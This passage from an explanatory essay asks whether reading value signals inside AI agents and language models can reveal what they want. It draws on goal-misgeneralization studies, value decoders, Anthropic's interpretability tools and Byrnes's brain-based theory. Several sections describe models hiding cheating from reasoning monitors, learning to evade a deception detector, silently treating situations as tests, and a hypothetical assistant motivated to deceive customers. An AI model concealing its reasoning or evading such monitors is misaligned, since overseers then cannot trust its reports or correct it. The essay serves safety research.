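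The program can also switch off whole layers. If an auditor turned off the extinction units and the response to a food cue returned, this would confirm that those units had been suppressing it. Neuroscientists can rarely intervene so precisely, because lesions often miss part of their target and viruses can spread beyond it.

Complete access wouldn't make every layer easy to interpret. The designers label the BLA's groups in advance, but a value in a frontal layer may be spread across many units. Rubicon includes a decoder for one such value, which uses a layer's activity to estimate the final reward and how uncertain that estimate is. The decoded value influences behaviour because the designers made the program count it as a reason to continue when calculating whether to give up.

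## Tests of value readouts in artificial agents

Researchers have tried to read value out of trained artificial networks. They began with game-playing agents that estimate value in a separate part of the network, and later studied language models, which usually have no such part.

### Agents with a critic

Many game-playing agents have two outputs. The policy gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates show whether an action turned out better than expected. If the estimate rises from 0.90 to 0.94 after a jump, training makes that jump more likely in similar situations. After training, the agent acts on the policy alone. The critic's value is therefore a signal for learning, the role Miller and colleagues propose for value in the rat OFC.

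In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent must get past enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin at the far right of each level. Only the coin brings a reward, so the critic's estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

To find out what the estimate depended on, the researchers divided it among the units of an earlier layer:

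share = unit's activity × average effect of that activity on the estimate

The average covers the range from no activity in the layer to its actual activity. The shares add up to the estimate minus a baseline. If the baseline is 60% and the estimate is 90%, for example, a coin might contribute 25 points, a wall 15 and a saw −10.

Coins usually had positive shares and enemies negative ones. The shares also explained some of the critic's mistakes. The critic's estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own figure for a saw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did.

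Hilton and colleagues then edited the network's weights so that later layers ignored the units that detected saws. Across 10,000 levels, failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. Making the saws invisible raised saw failures to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. The experiment confirms that the agent's behaviour depended on those units. It does not show that the behaviour depended on the value estimate, because the critic and the policy share the edited layer.

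Two researchers judged how many of a network's main features they could interpret, and the share was higher when the agent's training had been more varied. On average, they could interpret about 84% of the features when the agent had trained on 100,000 levels, but only 20% when it had trained on 100. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess which kind of network they were rating.

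Even the varied levels all ended with a coin and a long wall together. Suppose the network's value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would work equally well in training, so the number of points assigned to the coin is not a reliable measure of what the coin is worth to the agent.

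### When critic and policy disagree

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with a coin always at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

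The same group also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ignored the moved coin too. The test version of the game looked slightly different from the one that agent had trained on, which may have contributed. Even so, a careful analysis of the critic in ordinary levels had shown that coins raised the value estimate, and that finding did not predict the agent's behavior when the coin was moved.

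Langosco and colleagues next checked whether their agent's critic had learned the right goal even though its policy had not. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The critic and the policy had also learned different wrong goals. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to value the end wall and the policy had learned to move right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been during training, so an auditor with a perfect reading of the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the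 wall, it went through and kept moving right.

More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

### Value units in language models

Researchers look for value in a language model by training a decoder on its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) did this in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* for models solving mathematics problems and other tasks. They defined value as the probability that the model would reach the correct answer, which is closer to confidence than to desire.

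The researchers trained a small network, or decoder, to estimate this probability, then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The decoder worked about as well with less than 1% of a layer's units as with all of them. They call the remaining units "value neurons". When given one question that the model would answer correctly and one that it wouldn't, the decoder gave the first a higher value about 67% of the time on average, before the model had written anything. Chance would be 50%. Question length alone achieved 62%, and it did better than the decoder for one of the four models.

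Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1% of value units in a model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. When they switched off the same number of random units instead, accuracy was 74.6%. They tested only one layer on other tasks, and switching off its value units also affected other kinds of reasoning but had little effect on recalling facts.

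This shows that reasoning depends on the units, but it is weaker evidence that it does so because they encode value. Some units in language models have unusually large activity, and silencing them could disrupt reasoning whatever they encode. Xu and colleagues mention this possibility and call their causal evidence preliminary.

A second set of units tracked changes in the chance of success, much as dopamine neurons track prediction errors. If a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8, the prediction error is +0.5. The researchers had three models write four versions of each step and used a decoder for these errors to pick the best. Accuracy averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they picked at random. The signal can therefore help an outside observer choose between steps, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses it that way.

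### Right readings and wrong choices

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether language models act on the values that a decoder can find in them. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on two tasks.

In the first task, the model had to reach a goal on a grid of 25 cells within 24 moves. It could see only the four neighbouring cells, but its instructions listed everything it had already seen. The researchers defined the value of a move as minus the number of steps that would then remain to the goal, treating unseen cells as open. Suppose the model has just backed out of a dead end. Going back in would put it two cells from the goal in a straight line but eight steps away by an open route. Another move would put it four cells away in a straight line but six steps away by an open route. The values are −8 and −6, so the second move is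 better, although the first would be better under a rule based on straight-line distance.

The second task was a simulated web shop. The model searched for a product that matched a description and received a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how well its purchase matched. To estimate the value of clicking on a product, the researchers let the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the rewards.

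Linear decoders were trained on hidden states from before the model wrote any reasoning or chose an action. The grid decoder estimated the values of all four moves, and the shopping decoder predicted which of two products was the better click. The table compares how often the decoder and the agent were right in the same situations. Three of the "only agent right" figures come from subtracting the other figures from 100%.

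| Task and model | Both right | Only decoder right | Only agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS 20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

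When an agent made a wrong move, the decoder was still right more than 95% of the time on the grid and about 79 to 89% of the time in the shop. The agents often went back and forth between the same cells, and Qwen 7B did so on 81% of its grid attempts. Its hidden states contained information about which way to go, even though this wasn't apparent from its moves.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represented value without reliably using it. However, the decoder had learned from the correct answers, and it might have assembled the value of a move from information about obstacles that the model had never combined. That information was available, since the researchers could also decode about 96 to 98% of the map's cells correctly. But a linear decoder can't do much calculation, and it still ranked moves correctly where the agent had to take a detour. The grid results are therefore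 good evidence that the models had computed something close to the value of each move. The shopping results are less clear, because much of a product's value depends on how well its description matches the request, and a simple comparison of wording was already a strong predictor.

A "wrong" choice here is one that scores badly on the task. The experiment doesn't show whether the models' choices followed some other preference. Either way, an auditor who predicts an agent's actions from its decoded values could be wrong in a third or more of situations. The final step of the audit described for a Rubicon-style agent, letting copies act and comparing their choices with the readings, should reveal such a mismatch.

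### Changing the value signal

If a model fails to use a value signal, strengthening the signal might improve its choices. Luo and colleagues first shifted the hidden state along the direction the decoder reads, so that the decoder's estimate rose for the better action. These shifts were quite small and had little effect on the models' preferences, and larger shifts in the same direction helped only in some layers.

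The researchers then measured how hidden states change when value itself changes. On the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one cell was open in one and blocked in the other. In the shop, they compared two products on the same page. From many such pairs, they fitted the relation

change in hidden state = B × change in value

where B is a table of numbers that converts one into the other. To steer the model, they chose the change in value they wanted and added the corresponding change to its hidden state. They call this method Natural Value Transport. It shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, especially in later layers. Random changes of the same size did not, and nor did versions with the learned relation scrambled.

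The two methods differ much as a decoder, which can give weight to a unit merely because it cancels noise, differs from an encoding model. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two neurons, that unit A's activity rises by 5 for each unit of value, unit B doesn't respond to value, and the decoder's weights are 0.2 for A and −0.1 for B. Suppose the later layers, which select the action, respond to A + 2B. The table compares a natural rise in value with the smallest change in activity that would raise the decoder's estimate by the same amount.

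| Change | Unit A | Unit B | Decoder's estimate | Effect on action (A + 2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value rises by 1 | +5 | 0 | +1 | +5 |
| Smallest change to the estimate | +4 | −2 | +1 | 0 |

The decoder can't distinguish the two changes, but only the first affects the action. A direction can therefore be good for reading value but poor for controlling behaviour, though Luo and colleagues did not establish that this is why their first method failed.

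Another test combined the decoder with Natural Value Transport in a running agent. The decoder identified the better action, and Natural Value Transport pushed the model towards it. The table gives success rates for the grid task and average rewards for the shopping task, counting only shopping runs with a choice between several products.

| Task and model | Without steering | With steering | Choices changed |
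|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 14% | 30% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS 20B | 58% | 64% | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 59% | 68% | 37.3% |
| Shop, Qwen 7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS 20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| Shop, Qwen 32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

Steering improved all six results, but the gain for GPT-OSS on the grid was six more successes on only 100 maps. The decoder was right about 98% of the time for Qwen 7B on the grid, but the agent still failed on 70% of maps with steering. Unseen obstacles would account for some of those failures, since even the best move on a partial map can lead to a dead end. The best current models are far more capable than these and may use their value signals more or less effectively.

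### Translating activity into text

A value decoder measures only the quantity its designers trained it to measure. Newer tools translate a model's hidden states into ordinary language, so an auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One language model describes a hidden state in words, and a second reconstructs the hidden state from that description. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions.

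Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. But training doesn't explicitly reward a description for being true, so the two models could in principle converge on wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads a human reader. A description might also help an auditor find out which outcome a model is considering, but it doesn't measure how much that outcome is worth to the model.

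*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic already runs monitors on its deployed models that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

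Individual units can also help reveal what a model has learned. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected units by what activated them and what they contributed to the output, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, much as extinction suppresses a fear without erasing it.

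None of these studies examined an agent built on PVLV or Rubicon, so they can't show how often such an agent's choices would match the values in its labelled layers. Rubicon's designers intended its value layers to help select goals, whereas the critic in a CoinRun agent has no direct influence on action after training.

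## Whether a value audit would show what the agent wants

The case for a value audit rests on three premises:

1. An agent built on PVLV keeps what it has learned about value in parts that its designers can locate.
2. The units in those parts have labels, such as "food" or "water", which the designers assigned before training.
3. The values in those parts drive what the agent does.

If all three are true, an auditor who reads those parts should find out what the agent wants. Designers can largely guarantee the location, because they decide which connections learn from reward, but the labels and the link to action are less certain.

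### Labelled values as a simple form of interpretability

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has argued that labelled values would make an agent easier to understand. His argument starts from a theory, summarised in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, that divides the brain into two interacting systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits that control rewards, hormones and reflexes.

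Evolution could not have built in a circuit for recognising a particular cake, so something has to translate the thought of one into terms that innate circuits can use. Byrnes proposes that "Thought Assessors" do this. There are perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, and each learns to predict a different signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might predict a sweet taste and another pain, while a "valence" predictor estimates how good the current thought is overall. A thought here includes whatever the animal is perceiving, remembering or planning. The Steering Subsystem applies fixed rules to the predictions, and the animal keeps or drops the thought depending on the result.

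Byrnes points out that engineers could read such predictions too. The critic in a game-playing agent usually has a single output, but it could have one for each of three drives, which the agent would then add up.

| Plan | Curiosity | Human approval | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new tool | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Finish the user's report | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A single-output critic would give both plans a value of 1.0. The separate outputs show that the first plan's value comes mostly from curiosity and the second's mostly from approval. The designers could also change the agent's priorities immediately. If they halved the weight on curiosity, the totals would become 0.55 and 0.9, and the agent would prefer to finish the report.

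An auditor wouldn't need to understand a plan to see which drive supports it. An agent might use a brainstorming method because it helps the agent prove theorems, which helps it debug code, which earns approval. The approval output could be high from the start, even if nobody could tell what the agent was thinking about.

Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because it answers only the questions the designers chose in advance. He leaves open whether the answers would stay reliable in a very powerful agent. He also thinks the brain's specific predictors, such as those for taste, are mostly active in the seconds before an outcome, and that longer plans depend mainly on valence. The same could be true of an agent with PVLV's labelled units, which learn about cues and outcomes within a short trial. The food units might be inactive while the agent planned next week's meals, unless its designers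 gave each drive a separate long-range value.

### What a label refers to

A reading of 0.9 in the food units means the agent's current situation strongly predicts food, but it doesn't show which feature of the situation the agent would pursue. Byrnes argues that wants attach to concepts in a learned model of the world. People can like football only if they have a concept of football, and they can't plan to bring about something they have never conceived of.

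In his account, a concept gains value if it is active when something turns out better than expected. Someone who wins a prize may credit hard work or lucky underwear. A unit labelled "prize" could give the same reading in both cases, but what the person credits would change how they prepare for the next competition.

Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in a maze game for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests. A value unit labelled "goal" would have responded to the yellow line during training whether the agent had learned to seek the colour or the shape.

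An agent's concepts may also have no equivalent in human thought, or none in the real world. Byrnes gives the example of people who have a concept of ghosts. An auditor who found that such a concept was strongly connected to the food units would still have to work out what the concept meant.

A high reading may not even indicate a plan. Vividly imagining a cake could activate the concept of eating cake more than looking for a cash machine to buy one does, although looking for the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating cake. Byrnes expects the brain to have signals that distinguish plans from fantasies, and an auditor would need to find the equivalent in the agent.

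### Means and ends

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and open a door to reach food, and only the food brings a reward. In PVLV, a cue gains a connection to the food units if their activity rises just after the cue appears. The door gains one first because it comes just before the food. Once the door activates the food units by itself, the key comes just before a rise in their activity, so it gains a connection too. If the prediction falls by 10% with each step away from the food, the readings are:

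| What the agent encounters | Reward | Food units |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 1.00 |
| Door | 0 | 0.90 |
| Key | 0 | 0.81 |

An auditor who saw only the last column couldn't tell whether the agent wanted food and used keys to get it, or had come to want keys for their own sake.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) states the distinction formally. A reward function gives each state a number for how desirable it is in itself. A value function adds up the rewards expected to follow from the state, compared with the average, so a state can have a high value only because it leads somewhere good. The paper is about an AI that mistakes a person's means for their ends, but an auditor could make the same mistake about an AI.

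One test is to leave the door open, which makes the key useless. An agent that wanted only food should ignore the key. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with a game in which an agent used keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest it opened. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

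If the door were left open, the reading from PVLV's amygdala would still be 0.81, at least at first, because the connection from the key to the food units doesn't depend on the door. To see any effect of the open door, the auditor would have to look at a later stage, such as net utility in Rubicon, or watch what the agent did.

An object can also change a value estimate without being either a means or an end. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent in Crafter, a survival game. They changed only one thing in a scene and recorded how the critic's estimate shifted. The agent's inventory of tools and materials strongly influenced the estimate, partly because the critic used it as a sign of how far the game had progressed. The game offers a limited amount of reward, so a sword in the inventory could change the estimate by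 indicating how much reward was left.

### Two agents with the same readings

Two agents that want different things can produce the same readings. Suppose a company trains two assistants to solve customers' problems and rewards them when customers say they are satisfied. Both have a value unit labelled "approval", but the unit has learned to respond to the concept "the problem is solved" in assistant A and to "the customer believes the problem is solved" in assistant B.

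| Situation | Approval unit in A | Approval unit in B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, and the customer knows | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Not solved, and the customer knows | 0 | 0 |
| Not solved, but the customer believes it is | 0 | 0.9 |
| Solved, but the customer doesn't know yet | 0.9 | 0 |

If customers were nearly always right during training, both assistants would have learned almost entirely from the first two situations. An audit that tested only those two situations would produce identical reports on both assistants, even though assistant B has a motive to deceive customers.

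Readings can also match because a value doesn't specify a direction. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) describes an agent at a fork with two goals at equal distances, which have the same value but require opposite turns. Suppose one agent wants food ten steps to the left, another wants food ten steps to the right, and value falls by 5% per step. At the fork, both have a value of about 0.60. If the auditor moves each agent one step to the left, the values become 0.63 and 0.57, respectively. The auditor can therefore tell the agents apart by comparing readings at several positions, but not from a reading at the fork alone.

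### Situations the audit leaves out

An audit can detect a wrong goal only if it includes a situation in which that goal and the intended one lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these "distinguishing levels". In one of its games, a mouse should find cheese but could instead learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is, and a test with the cheese in that corner would not reveal the difference. In another, the mouse could learn to look for the dish that the cheese usually sits on. The researchers also scored the trained agents on reaching the corner or the dish. The results suggested that agents that missed the cheese were mostly pursuing these other goals competently, not failing to navigate.

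Such a test is difficult to design without first guessing what wrong goal the agent might have. Random testing avoids the need to guess but can miss rare cases. Suppose an auditor presents 50,000 random situations, as in the earlier example. If one situation in 10,000 would expose the wrong goal, the chance of missing it every time is only 0.7%. If only one in a million would expose it, the chance is 95%. If the auditor's method never generates such a situation, running more tests will not expose the goal.

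Wants can also change after the audit. Byrnes says he has never taken cocaine and is mostly indifferent to the thought of taking it, although he believes it would produce intense feelings. In his theory, Thought Assessors learn much more from direct experience than from reading. An audit would correctly find that he had little desire for cocaine, but the result might be badly out of date after he had tried it once. A change in the body can have a similar effect without any new experience of the outcome, as it did when the salt lever suddenly appealed to sodium-deficient rats.

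### What else can decide the action

Even an accurate value may not determine what the agent does. The agent may act out of habit even after the outcome has lost its value. In Rubicon, an agent already pursuing a goal gives extra weight to finishing it. The language models Luo and colleagues tested often made a worse move even when a decoder could identify the better one from their hidden states.

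In Byrnes's theory, the Steering Subsystem normally uses the valence predictor's estimate, but it can replace that estimate with one based on the body's state and the other predictions. Suppose the thought of ordering a cake for next week has an estimated valence of 0.6, and another predictor gives it 0.8 for "will lead to eating". If the person feels sick, the Steering Subsystem might subtract the second number from the first, which makes the thought unattractive at −0.2 even though its learned valence is still 0.6.

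The person may order the cake anyway. Byrnes suggests that they could think of themselves as someone who plans ahead, and the Thought Assessors would evaluate that thought differently. Predicting the agent's behaviour would therefore require knowing which thoughts it is likely to have and how it values each.

### Byrnes's objections to PVLV

Byrnes praises Mollick and colleagues' 2020 paper and says it introduced him to the idea that the amygdala has separate zones for different outcomes. But he disagrees with the model on two main points.

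PVLV has only a single dopamine signal. Mollick and colleagues discuss evidence that dopamine neurons differ, but Byrnes says they don't include this in the model. The amygdala has to learn reactions to both good and bad events from the same signal, so the model gives the units for good events different dopamine receptors from the units for bad events. Byrnes objects that this permanently assigns each reaction to good events or to bad ones. But an animal may salivate in expectation of salt whether the salt will be good for it, because it is short of sodium, or bad for it, because it has just had too much. Some evidence supports separate signals. Zhang and colleagues found that dopamine affected extinction differently in the front and back of the BLA in mice.

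Byrnes also thinks PVLV gives the hypothalamus and brainstem too small a role. In his view, these regions should combine predictions from the amygdala and striatum with information about the body before influencing dopamine neurons. As evidence, he cites the lack of a direct connection from the amygdala to the lateral habenula, a region that makes dopamine neurons pause. Mollick and colleagues found this puzzling, but Byrnes would expect it because he thinks the amygdala's signals go to the hypothalamus and brainstem first. Mollick told him that, in their theory, information about the body can reach the ventral striatum through the hypothalamus and prefrontal cortex, but Byrnes still expects problems with learning.

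This disagreement affects where an auditor should look. In PVLV, the designers assign each outcome to the reward units or the punishment units, so an auditor can learn from the label whether the outcome is good or bad for the agent. In an agent built on Byrnes's theory, a reading of 0.9 for salt would mean only that salt was likely. The rules in the artificial Steering Subsystem would determine whether salt was currently good or bad, so the auditor would need to read those too. They could be easier to read than learned weights, because the designers would have written them.

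The labels might also refer to reactions rather than outcomes. Byrnes thinks the amygdala's zones correspond to reactions such as salivating or flinching. A "salivation" unit could respond to several foods, so the auditor couldn't tell from it which food the agent expected. If the agent had several dopamine-like signals, the auditor would also need to record each one, since one part of the agent could be learning from a signal that had little effect on the other parts.

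These are mainly objections to PVLV as a theory of the brain. An agent built exactly on PVLV would have one dopamine signal by design. But designers who wanted more flexible behaviour might have to change the model in the ways Byrnes suggests, and auditors using a method developed for the original would then examine the wrong parts of the agent.

### Training on the readout

If an audit found an unwanted value, the designers might want to penalise the agent whenever the reading was high. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, who write about AI risk, have both warned against this. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes their warnings and agrees with them about language models. An agent can avoid the penalty by losing the unwanted value or by representing it in a way the auditor's tool doesn't detect. The penalty encourages both,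 and the second would make the audit useless.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar result from a small training run that penalised a model's written reasoning. The model used 61% fewer terms related to cheating, but the share of cheating it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent could avoid the most direct form of this problem. He argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and learns them in different ways. If a tool reads the agent's beliefs and the reward changes only the agent's desires, training doesn't directly alter what the tool reads.

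He later added a caveat. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for deceiving someone but loses 2 if this triggers a deception detector that reads its beliefs. A deceptive plan that triggers the detector scores −1, and one that doesn't scores +1. Training wouldn't directly create the second plan, but if the agent came up with it by chance, the reward would make the agent more likely to repeat it.

This defence is weaker for a value audit, which reads desires instead of beliefs. In PVLV, dopamine affects how the amygdala's weights change, so a penalty that altered the dopamine signal could alter the weights the auditor relies on. The designers could reduce this risk by making each labelled unit learn only from whether its outcome arrives. The agent might still learn to pursue its aims through plans that the labelled units don't respond to.

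The safest policy is to keep the readings out of training altogether. However, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post from February 2026, argues that training on model internals might greatly improve safety and that only research can establish whether it would. A critic replied in the comments that interpretability tools should serve as a "held-out test set for alignment". Researchers test neural decoders on held-out trials for the same reason.

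### How auditors could respond

Auditors could address some of these problems by testing far more situations. They could use the method of Naderi and colleagues, changing one feature of a scene at a time, and then try combinations. A simulated world with 30 features, each either present or absent, would have about 1.07 billion combinations. At 1,000 tests per second, testing them all would take about 12 days. With 40 features it would take about 35 years, so testing every combination is realistic only for simple worlds.

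Replaying the agent's own experience would add situations that auditors might never have thought of. If the agent did something unexpected, auditors could run the recorded moment through a saved copy of the agent and see which value units became active. They could then run it through older copies to find out when that response developed. But replay covers only what has already happened to the agent.

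Auditors could also edit a value and watch what the agent does. If they removed the connection between the key and the food units and the agent stopped collecting keys, that would be good evidence that the connection had been driving the behavior. To find out whether keys were only a means to food, they could run a devaluation test by setting the value of food to zero. If the agent kept collecting keys, it had probably stored a value for the key itself, although it might have learned to collect keys only to get food.

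Combining the audit with interpretability research on the world model would address the weakness of the labels more directly. Instead of presenting thousands of situations, auditors could list the concepts most strongly connected to each value unit. The two assistants' lists would differ even if no customer had ever been mistaken, with "the problem is solved" at the top of one and "the customer believes the problem is solved" at the top of the other.

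This would work only if the auditors could identify the concepts correctly. Byrnes has suggested that designers might go further and set the values of particular concepts by hand, and many of the unsolved problems he lists with that idea would affect an audit too. A concept may apply in unexpected ways when the agent learns something new or considers an unusual plan. A young agent won't yet have the concepts its designers care about most. The agent's own intentions may be especially hard to find, because researchers can't locate them just by presenting pictures or sounds and seeing which units respond.

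### Studying the reward functions instead

Some researchers think neuroscience can help more by explaining the innate reward functions from which learned values develop. Byrnes thinks the circuits behind human social instincts are especially important to understand and badly neglected. The Asterisk essay proposes that evolution gave the brain many specialised "cost functions", each training part of the cortex.

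*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists decoding value from the brain separately from interpretability. It classifies inferring the brain's reward functions as a contribution to specification, which means defining what an AI system should do. A value audit is a form of assurance, which means checking that an AI system works as intended, and the paper puts using neuroscience methods to look inside AI systems in that category.

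Working on the reward function has practical advantages over auditing learned values. Designers choose the reward function before training, so a better one could prevent an unwanted value from forming, whereas an audit can only find that value afterwards. The reward function also stays the same unless someone alters it, while the agent's learned values change.

A good reward function doesn't guarantee that an agent will want good things. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agents for opening chests, but the agents learned to hoard keys. Byrnes makes a similar point about people. He thinks the brain's innate rewards respond to the belief that a friend is happy or suffering, even when the friend is far away. He notes that these rewards often don't make people reliably kind, though in theory they should. For instance, someone could protect their own feelings by avoiding news of a friend's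 troubles.

Designers would therefore still need an audit, and knowing the reward function could make it more efficient. If the reward depends on what a customer believes, the auditors know to test cases where the customer is wrong.
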